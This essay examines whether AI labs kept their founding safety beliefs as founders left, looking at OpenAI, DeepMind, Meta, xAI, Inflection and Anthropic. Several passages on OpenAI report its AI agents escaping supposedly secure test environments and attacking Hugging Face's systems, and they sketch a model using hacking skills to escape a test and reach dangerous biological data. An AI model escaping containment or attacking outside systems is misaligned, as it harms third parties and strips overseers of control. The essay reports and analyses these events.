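OpenAI's clearest broken promise on safety was about computing power. When it launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that month. That amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. Even so, the team never received it, according to Fortune reporting recounted by Obsolete.

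OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Also in May, OpenAI set up a committee to advise on important safety decisions, and in August it added Zico Kolter, an academic specialist in AI security, to its board. A committee can delay a dangerous release, but these measures did not supply the missing computing power or research.

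That October OpenAI also broke up the AGI Readiness team, which Brundage had advised. Its economists went to work for the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Brundage helped hand over some projects to a Mission Alignment team that a colleague, Joshua Achiam, was building. Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, left in July 2026.

Heidecke's exit came in the same week. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who would take the new post of vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. A reasonable argument for doing this is that safety researchers can influence a model's design more easily if they work with the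 people training it, whereas a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. The disadvantage is that the same manager becomes responsible for both making progress and deciding when to stop.

The next reorganisation is disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) explains in an update that both sides agree OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as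 biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. They disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

How the work is divided matters more than the word. Splitting it by subject may mean each risk is handled by someone who understands it better. But some dangers cross subjects. For example, a model might use hacking skills to escape a test and then get access to dangerous biological data. A specialist in either field could miss that combination, so Jain would have to notice it.

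A list of closed teams may make OpenAI's record look worse than it is, since fast-growing companies reorganise all kinds of teams, and the same researchers may continue the same work under a new manager. The computing power and staff time OpenAI gives to the problem each year would be a more useful measure. The one time OpenAI published a target, it apparently missed it.

### Stopping when models escaped

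In 2026 OpenAI had to act on its stated fear of losing control of AI. After its AI agents escaped a test in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, less than three weeks after the disputed change to the Preparedness team.

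Despite the improvements, agents escaped again from a supposedly secure test environment in September, and OpenAI stopped training for a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. About a week later, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

Pausing the training of its best models sets back a company in a close race, and managers who cared only about speed would have looked for a way to continue. The cancelled launch is arguably better evidence, because no emergency forced the cancellation. Almost three months after OpenAI's managers had put safety under a research leader, they accepted an unwelcome result from the company's tests. That counts against the view that the merger had made the tests a formality.

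The pauses are also consistent with Robinson's criticism. OpenAI acted only after a failure, fixed what it thought was wrong and then had another failure of the same kind. A nuclear operator that worked like this would lose its licence. The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders will make sacrifices to limit a danger they have just seen. The founders' idea was more demanding because it required precautions against a danger that nobody had seen yet.

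These events also complicate the argument that belief in danger fades because only a catastrophe can confirm it, since an escape that does limited harm can confirm part of that belief. People who joined OpenAI long after the founders left could learn from such an escape directly, without being taught what the founders thought.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control over the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the proposal the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing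 each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

For a yardstick they chose perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier in an appeal that Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and, before each one, assigns probabilities to everything that could come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*th, its average error, or loss, is

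loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where the sum covers all *N* tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had contributed to OpenAI's research on how loss falls as models grow, replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks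 and is rewarded for success. Labs measure loss before that stage, when a model has learned only to predict text, so a company could stay under the limit while making its models much better at science or programming.

Kaplan's objection to the measure is strong, but it doesn't apply to the idea of limits. He agreed that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. So years after Kaplan stopped contributing to OpenAI's research, he and the company's present leaders still believe that AGI's successors could escape control.

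It is less certain how much the proposal commits OpenAI to. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind. The Charter committed OpenAI to stand aside on its own, whereas the new proposal asks all labs to slow down together. That may well be more realistic, but it lets each company wait for the others.

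Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kokotajlo, who had left in protest two years earlier, thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Kaplan had not yet released Anthropic's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both Pachocki and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's praise carries more weight than praise from OpenAI's staff would, because he is one of the company's sternest critics among former employees.

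OpenAI's focus has also shifted from AGI in the Charter to superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives as the company's "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control. This shift looks fair if AI has already passed the level that worried the founders, but it also postpones when the most demanding commitments apply.

### Lost founders, money, hiring or the leaders who stayed

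Founders leaving can't explain the earliest changes. OpenAI removed open sharing from its mission in the same year that Musk left, but by the company's account, he had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI. The remaining founders then created the for-profit arm while Sutskever, who later came to represent caution, was still chief scientist. The departures of Sutskever and Schulman fit the later changes better, since OpenAI closed the Superalignment team as soon as its leaders had gone. But the team had reportedly gone almost a year without the computing power it was promised while Sutskever still co-led it.

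Commercial success seems to explain only some of the changes at OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. In Hao's account, the product set off a rush for funding that Sutskever could not control and that strengthened Altman. But OpenAI also made its biggest promises about safety after the release, launching both the Superalignment and Preparedness teams in 2023. Success seems to have made it easier to announce such teams while making it harder to give them what they needed, because a popular product could use the same chips. Money probably also influenced which research survived. In 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, it cut back work on video, hardware and science and concentrated on products for businesses, according to 智东西.

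Rapid hiring diluted the original staff. Even if nobody had left between November 2023 and October 2024, more than half of the employees at the end of that period would have been new. But dilution is a poor explanation for the crisis of November 2023, because most of the staff sided with Altman before the newest recruits arrived. After the board dismissed him, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, including Brundage, signed a letter calling for his return. Signing didn't necessarily mean rejecting concerns about safety, since some people feared the company would collapse, and at least one signatory later had second thoughts.

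The views of the leaders who stayed explain more. Before the founding, Altman wrote in an email that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should get there first. A person who believes that will see falling behind as a danger in itself, and can sincerely worry about AGI while still giving the next model priority over a safety team whose work may not produce results for years. OpenAI has acted much more in line with that email than with the Charter's promise to stand aside.

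Altman and Brockman, the two founders who lead OpenAI, have somewhat different views and can't be treated as holding a single founding belief. In November 2026, Altman said they agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. He backed away from the promise after intense criticism, according to New York Times reporting described in Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026). Two months later, he co-authored the proposal for shared limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that labs should agree on rules without legislators.

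This explanation partly overlaps with the loss of founders. As people who disagreed with Altman left, his views gained more weight, which made the company less attractive to others who disagreed. Kokotajlo described something similar when he said that the majority shapes what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. The 2024 departures resulted from the leaders' priorities and also reduced later resistance to them.

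The leaders' views don't fully explain 2026 either. Altman and Brockman had been in charge throughout, so something else must have led to the two pauses and the call for limits. The most likely cause is the escapes, together with pressure from staff, the public and competitors who were also calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a slowdown before Altman backed it. People who left OpenAI still concerned about the danger may therefore have helped revive that concern there.

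### Gwern's forecast of decline

In *Is OpenAI OK?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that OpenAI's early advantage had been taste. A few people with far less money than DeepMind or Google had bet on making language models larger just as this began to work, and most of them had since left. Gwern expected that without them OpenAI could coast for years on the method they had discovered, looking "glossier" and reporting bigger financial numbers while gradually losing its lead. Eventually it would miss the next big idea and become "just another place to work". Gwern thought that either this would happen or the departures would hardly matter, with little chance of anything in between.

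The technical half of the forecast has done badly so far. Gwern asked whether OpenAI had enough ideas for a GPT-6, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September 2026. In September 2024 it had released o1, the first widely used model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other labs soon adopted the approach. Gwern had allowed that an early version of this research might be great, but the forecast implied that a company without taste would miss new ideas of this sort. OpenAI was still among the leading labs in December 2026.

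Gwern was more accurate about people. Schulman and Durk Kingma, two of the eleven founders, went to Anthropic, and OpenAI's cuts to exploratory projects in 2026 are what one would expect of a company that had become more conventional. Gwern also warned that a lab which drove out its safety researchers would be eating its "seed-corn", arguing that safety research had often made models more useful. OpenAI did lose time to safety problems in 2026, but these were failures of containment rather than a shortage of ideas, and nobody has shown that the researchers who left would have prevented those failures.

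The forecast has no deadline, and Gwern expected the decline to begin long before outsiders could see it, so a defender can always say that the forecast will still come true. After two years, though, it looks like a mistake to treat OpenAI as either healthy or in hidden decline. OpenAI kept its ability to build advanced AI after losing most of the people who had developed that ability. Its caution depended much more on who was in charge and on what had recently gone wrong.

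## What happened at DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Inflection when founders left?

Other labs provide some evidence about two things OpenAI's history can't show: how an outside owner affects founding beliefs, and what happens when nearly all the founders leave. OpenAI has no parent company, and two of its most powerful founders stayed. DeepMind and Meta's research lab both had parent companies, and important founding rules gave way at each while the founders who cared about them still worked there. xAI lost eleven of its twelve founders, but the twelfth, Elon Musk, had always set its direction. Inflection is the only one of the four where the founders clearly left before the company changed.

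| Lab | Founding belief | Founders who left | Founders who stayed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | AGI is achievable and should serve science and humanity | Mustafa Suleyman, 2019 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg | Google, since 2014 |
| Meta's research lab (2013) | Researchers should publish their work openly | Yann LeCun, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, who recruited him | Meta, which Zuckerberg controls |
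| xAI (2023) | An AI that seeks the truth will be safe | Eleven co-founders, 2024–26 | Elon Musk | SpaceX, since February 2026 |
| Inflection (2022) | Everyone should have a kind, personal AI | Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, 2024 | Reid Hoffman, on the board | Private investors |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | A lab should build safe superintelligence and nothing else | Daniel Gross, 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy | Private investors |

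### The conditions of DeepMind's sale

DeepMind's founders got two protections when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The Guardian reported that the public learned of the board only through a leak, and that years later DeepMind still would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

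Both protections depended on Google's goodwill. After the sale, the people with the most reason to enforce the agreement worked for Google, which was bound by it. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, meaning they would work whether or not Google kept its word. He later focused on building trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when safety questions came up.

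Suleyman, who had been closely involved in DeepMind's work on ethics, went on leave in August 2019 and took a job at Google that December. He later acknowledged that he had driven staff too hard, so he does not appear to have left over a disagreement about AGI. Hassabis is still chief executive, and Legg is chief AGI scientist.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Patel's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* describes Google as turning to Hassabis to regain the lead. The merger gave Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, more authority than he had ever had. It also gave him many colleagues who had never chosen to join DeepMind, and made his lab responsible for Gemini, the model behind Google's AI products. He had previously kept some distance from commercial work, and had surprised staff by not prioritizing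 a financial trading project. This distance became much harder to keep once Google's main business depended on his lab.

### Dropping the ban on weapons

Google's first AI principles, published in 2018, ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and his co-author announced the change in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They promised instead to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks", and to consider whether the work needed custom research or could use widely available technology.

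Hassabis denied that this was a change of belief, telling Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he denied having compromised on the terms of the sale in order to build AGI, and said the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Turner replies that Hassabis can't maintain that nothing changed, because he announced the changes himself.

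Hassabis is partly right, since Google's 2018 principles did include a rule about weighing benefits and risks. But they also contained outright bans, which are meant to remove the need to weigh each case, especially under pressure from a large customer. Treating the weighing as the real principle all along is a clear example of reinterpretation.

Hassabis gave two reasons for the new policy. The first was that the world had become more dangerous, and democracies needed help with things like cyber defence and protection against biological attacks. The second was that capable models had become widely available, so a refusal by Google would no longer keep the technology from anyone. The first reason would justify an exception for defensive work, but Google could have added one without deleting the rest of the old policy. The second is weaker for the best models than for ordinary ones, since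 Hassabis told Perrigo that freely available models were "maybe not quite as good" as the top proprietary ones.

Hassabis's beliefs about AGI barely changed. He told Perrigo that it was perhaps five to ten years away, that keeping control of it would be extremely difficult and that society might not be ready. His standard for AGI was still high. It would need all of a human's cognitive abilities, and he would test whether it could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. The post that dropped the ban on weapons also announced a stricter version of DeepMind's safety framework, which now covered the risk of an AI deliberately undermining human control. In July 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he called for an American standards body to govern companies that build the most advanced models.

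### The agreement with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalls that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Google signed in April, and Turner left on 9 June.

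He argues that colleagues who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, including Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had three honest options. They could explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer stood by it, or resign. He also thinks the contract disproves the argument for staying involved in order to have influence, because that involvement produced no binding restrictions on the issue where the founders' position had been clearest.

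Turner's argument is serious, but he is judging private negotiations by their result. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and he is guessing when he writes that Dean never threatened to resign. He bases his view that Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's on reports of the contract. Still, if Hassabis did win concessions, he has not told the staff who were asking for them. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged employees to trust its leaders but that "it's all left very broad".

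Employees had once stopped such work. In 2018 more than 4,600 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and at least 13 resigned. Google let the contract lapse, according to TechSpot. In 2026 staff wrote another letter, asking Google to reject all classified work, but Google went ahead.

Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that DeepMind had been "a dream company" with the aura of a place devoted to research. So the founders' reputation was still attracting recruits after the merger, and it made the military work more shocking to at least one of them. By the time she left, she no longer believed that DeepMind's technology would have a net positive effect on society. The BBC reported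 that others had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), but we can't tell from a handful of resignations what the thousands who stayed believe.

### Would an independent DeepMind have refused?

Suleyman's exit does little to explain why the ban on weapons ended, since he left more than five years earlier and Hassabis helped announce the new policy. Google's ownership of DeepMind explains more. Hassabis needs enormous computing power to reach AGI, and Perrigo points out that only a few companies have it, which gives Google leverage over him. Google could also sell DeepMind's models through its cloud business, so DeepMind's founders could object to a military contract but not stop it.

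Yet Hassabis may have changed his mind. TechSpot reports that he said he was comfortable with Google's position, and nothing he has said publicly suggests that Google forced him to accept it. DeepMind might not have refused even if it were independent. OpenAI, which has no parent company, also reached an agreement with the Pentagon, and EconoTimes lists Google among eight companies that the US Department of War said in May had agreements on classified networks. Anthropic, whose founders still run it, refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted serious damage to its business.

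At DeepMind, Google's ownership probably mattered more than the departure of founders, and Hassabis's own beliefs may have mattered as much as either. His continued presence may even have made the change easier, because he could endorse it himself, whereas the managers in Bednar and Brown's study had to invoke the approval of a leader who had died.

### Meta and the sceptic

Zuckerberg hired LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to set up Facebook's AI research lab in December 2013. LeCun wanted researchers to publish their work and share their code, as they would at a university. His doubts about language models came later, so they weren't among the lab's founding beliefs. He argues that a system trained to predict the next word learns too little about the physical world, and that it can't plan because it has no internal model for testing actions before taking them. His alternative, set out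 in a 2022 paper, is to train a system to predict an abstract summary of what comes next in, say, a video, ignoring details such as the exact movement of every leaf. He believes that machines will eventually match people, but dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. He has also dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival.

The commitment to openness held at first after LeCun handed over the running of the lab in 2018 and became Meta's chief AI scientist. His successors kept publishing, and in 2023 the lab's researchers produced Llama, a language model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) Meta shared with other researchers. Openness also helped Meta by attracting scientists who wanted to publish and by undercutting rivals who charged for their models, while Meta earned its money from advertising.

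LeCun's scepticism never shaped Meta's strategy in the same way. After ChatGPT appeared, Zuckerberg set up a separate group to build products from language models, and in January 2024 he announced that Meta would build general intelligence. LeCun's lab kept working on its alternative, so his belief survived as a research project while the company invested in the approach he doubted.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which took in LeCun's lab. A month later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the group, including some in LeCun's lab, and in November LeCun announced he was leaving to start his own company. In April 2026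 the group released its first model, Muse Spark, without its weights, though Meta hoped to open-source later versions.

LeCun therefore left after the change, much as people who don't fit an organisation leave it in Schneider's account of attrition. His scepticism survived no better than other labs' belief that AI is dangerous. If anything it was more vulnerable, because the company's owner would have had to accept that the technology all his competitors were selling was a dead end.

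Meta may also have been right to overrule LeCun. Language models and the systems built on them have kept improving quickly, and a company that had waited for his alternative would have had little to sell in the meantime. If so, Zuckerberg's change of technical direction was justified, but that would not explain Meta's retreat from openness. Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for that, although keeping a model closed also keeps it from competitors. LeCun is now pursuing his approach at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

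### xAI after its co-founders

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The company's stated aim was to understand the universe. Musk argued that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would be safe because it would find humanity interesting and want to preserve it.

Elon Musk recruited eleven co-founders to xAI, and all had reportedly left by 27 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Seven left in under seven weeks, starting eight days after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Jimmy Ba, who co-invented one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks, reportedly left amid tensions over demands to improve the models. Igor Babuschkin, who had left in August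 2025, said he wanted to fund research on AI safety. Few of the others gave reasons related to AI's dangers.

Musk's messages to staff that year were about catching up. After Ba and another co-founder, Tony Wu, resigned, he reorganised the company and told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Fortune (2026) reported that he said the SpaceX deal was meant to build data centres in orbit, which he considers the cheapest way to produce computing power for AI. In August, after SpaceX had bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, he reportedly told its staff that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays this from The Information, which spoke to five anonymous insiders.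 In November, Musk's AI group, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, laid off around 60 people who worked on video and images, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

The Next Web concludes that no amount of money can rebuild a research culture once its creators have left. That may be true of research skill, although OpenAI's record suggests otherwise. The conclusion applies less to beliefs, because xAI's theory of safety was Musk's, and he never left.

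The theory ran into trouble in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced antisemitic posts while nine of the eleven co-founders still worked at the company. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* reports that Musk had at times intervened to make Grok "less woke", which briefly led it to support extreme positions. An AI can hardly be devoted to the truth if its owner adjusts it whenever he dislikes its answers. Musk would presumably reply that he was correcting a bias in Grok's training data, but then Grok's truthfulness depends on his judgement about which answers are biased.

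Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued in June 2026, alleging that the company illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that trying to put guardrails on Grok's development made him a target for the company's leaders. These are one side's allegations, but if a court upheld them, they would show selection working quickly, because colleagues who saw him go would have learned what kind of objection was unwelcome.

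### Inflection and Safe Superintelligence

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 and founded Inflection that year with Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. They wanted to give everyone a personal AI that was kind and supportive. They registered the company as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit. Their chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023, and Inflection raised $1.3 billion a month later.

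In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan moved to Microsoft with most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Pi stayed online but was no longer the company's focus. Inflection kept its name, its legal form and one founder on its board, but these did not preserve its original purpose after the people who had worked on it left.

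Suleyman took some of his beliefs with him. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and stay under their control. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI on its own until the previous month, which limited what he could attempt in his first year and a half there. He also does not decide whom Microsoft sells to. He had helped to obtain DeepMind's ban on military use, but Microsoft had no such ban, and in April 2025 an employee interrupted his speech at the company's anniversary event to protest against its supply of AI to Israel's military.

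Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded a month after leaving OpenAI, was meant to avoid such conflicts. Its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and it would sell nothing until it had built one. Gross, a co-founder and its chief executive, left in June 2025 for Meta, which had tried to buy the company. Sutskever took over his job. The stated aim stayed the same, and Gross's departure does not seem to have changed the plan. But Sutskever was rethinking it by that November, when he said in an interview that he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was capable of.

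### What five labs can establish

These cases, like OpenAI's, show that founding beliefs don't always last exactly as long as the founders do, but five labs are too few to establish how much each cause contributes. Inflection lost its founders, most of its staff and its business model within weeks, so nobody can say which loss mattered most.

Most of the changes also came after ChatGPT, which made AI far more valuable and intensified competition for every lab at once. That could explain the merger at Google, the superintelligence group at Meta and Musk's talk of velocity, regardless of who had left. The effects of ownership and competition are also hard to separate, because a parent company usually starts to interfere when its rivals get ahead. A better comparison would need a lab whose owner left it alone throughout the boom, and none of these five fits. Even Safe Superintelligence, which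 comes closest, has investors who will eventually expect a return.

Evidence from inside the labs is also uneven. The critics who have written long accounts of DeepMind disagreed strongly enough to resign. Most of xAI's co-founders have said little about why they left, and most of Inflection's former staff now work for Microsoft. Outsiders know much more about what Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk have said and done than about what their employees believe, which may make the leaders look more decisive than they were.

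## Did Anthropic's founding beliefs hold while its founders stayed?

Anthropic is the natural comparison for the other labs because none of its founders has left. Its senior safety researchers still believe, and say publicly, that AI could be catastrophic. But Anthropic no longer tries to avoid speeding up AI progress, and in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Departures therefore can't be the only reason labs give up their early commitments.

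### The founders in 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. The other five founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven came from OpenAI and now lead Anthropic, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), and together they control just over half of shareholder votes.

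Ben Mann, who helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI and has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, is arguably an eighth cofounder, but he has no say in how the founders vote. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". All the founders are still at Anthropic, whether or not Mann is counted as one.

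But a long pause would now cost the seven co-founders far more than it would have in 2021. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's stake at about $14 billion. They have promised to give most of it away, so a pause would also cost the causes they want to fund far more than it would have then.

### What founders take to a new company

People who leave one organisation to start another tend to copy the one they left. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. At 137 of them, at least one founder had worked for another local firm within the previous three years. Phillips compared these new firms with their parent firms on the areas of law they practised and the number of associates (junior lawyers) per partner. The new firms most resembled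 their parents when a founder had been a name partner, one of the senior lawyers the parent firm was named after. Firms started by ordinary partners were no more like their parents than firms started by associates.

A founder's old rank also affected the new firm's chances. Firms started by former name partners failed at 0.44 times the rate of those started by former associates. But coming from a large firm helped only the lower-ranked founders. Phillips had predicted this, reasoning that senior people have invested more in their old firm's routines and bring some that don't suit a small firm.

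Phillips estimates that a law firm's hazard of failure roughly quadrupled when someone left to found a competitor, and that this effect would take about 14 years to wear off. The damage was worse when the two firms did similar work. OpenAI has thrived since Anthropic's founders left, even though the companies sell much the same products, so the comparison with law firms is limited.

Phillips measured structure and services, not convictions. The study also can't show whether founders learned a practice at the old firm or brought it there.

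Ellis, Aharonson and colleagues (2017), in *Imprinting through inheritance*, studied how entrepreneurial proclivity, roughly how inclined a firm's people are to start new ventures, passes through three generations of firms. Conditions in the founding era strongly influenced the first generation. They affected the second only through the first, and the second in turn influenced the third. The strength of the inheritance also depended on whether founders thought like the employees who might later start their own firms.

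If beliefs about AGI pass from one lab to another in this way, Anthropic inherited them from OpenAI as it was when Anthropic's founders worked there, not as it was when it was announced in 2015. Which beliefs the founders kept would depend on how much they agreed with OpenAI's leaders.

### What Anthropic took from OpenAI and what it rejected

Anthropic's founders shared OpenAI's belief that making language models larger would keep producing more capable AI, and several had worked on this before they left. They also kept a version of OpenAI's argument for joining the race to AGI. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to get there first, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safety-minded lab to be among the leaders.

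Anthropic's founders rejected the openness and non-profit form that OpenAI began with in 2015, though OpenAI had moved away from both while they worked there. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the legal form Inflection also chose. Its policy on competitors includes no promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it.

Amodei's beliefs predate both companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He may therefore have brought his worries to OpenAI instead of learning them there. He also wondered whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Someone who accepts this has a reason to build AI,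 which gets stronger the less they trust the other builders.

### From holding back to speeding up

In its 2023 statement of core views, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and released it only when the gap between it and public models had narrowed. Some outsiders took this attitude as a promise never to advance the state of the art, though many employees have disputed that Anthropic made one.

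That description no longer fits the company. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing as a business plan centred on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

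Anthropic's founders could reply that their restraint made sense only while it slowed other labs down. Holding Claude back in 2022 may have delayed a race, whereas by 2026 several other labs would have carried on regardless. That argument is fair, but it also means the rule lasted only until following it would have put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter precautions for more capable models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's work on the subject, Anthropic described its "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. This commitment would apply whenever the company could not comply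 with the safety procedures for the next level.

Like OpenAI's Charter, the policy came more than two years after the company's founding. Anthropic has revised it eight times, and these are the changes that matter most here:

| Version | Commitment on pausing | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause or delay if safeguards fall behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept, with less specific safeguards | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; made full assessments less frequent |
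| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept | Dropped a promise to define each level's tests before reaching it |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept | Stopped requiring level-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced by promises that depend on competitors | Added public safety goals and regular risk reports |
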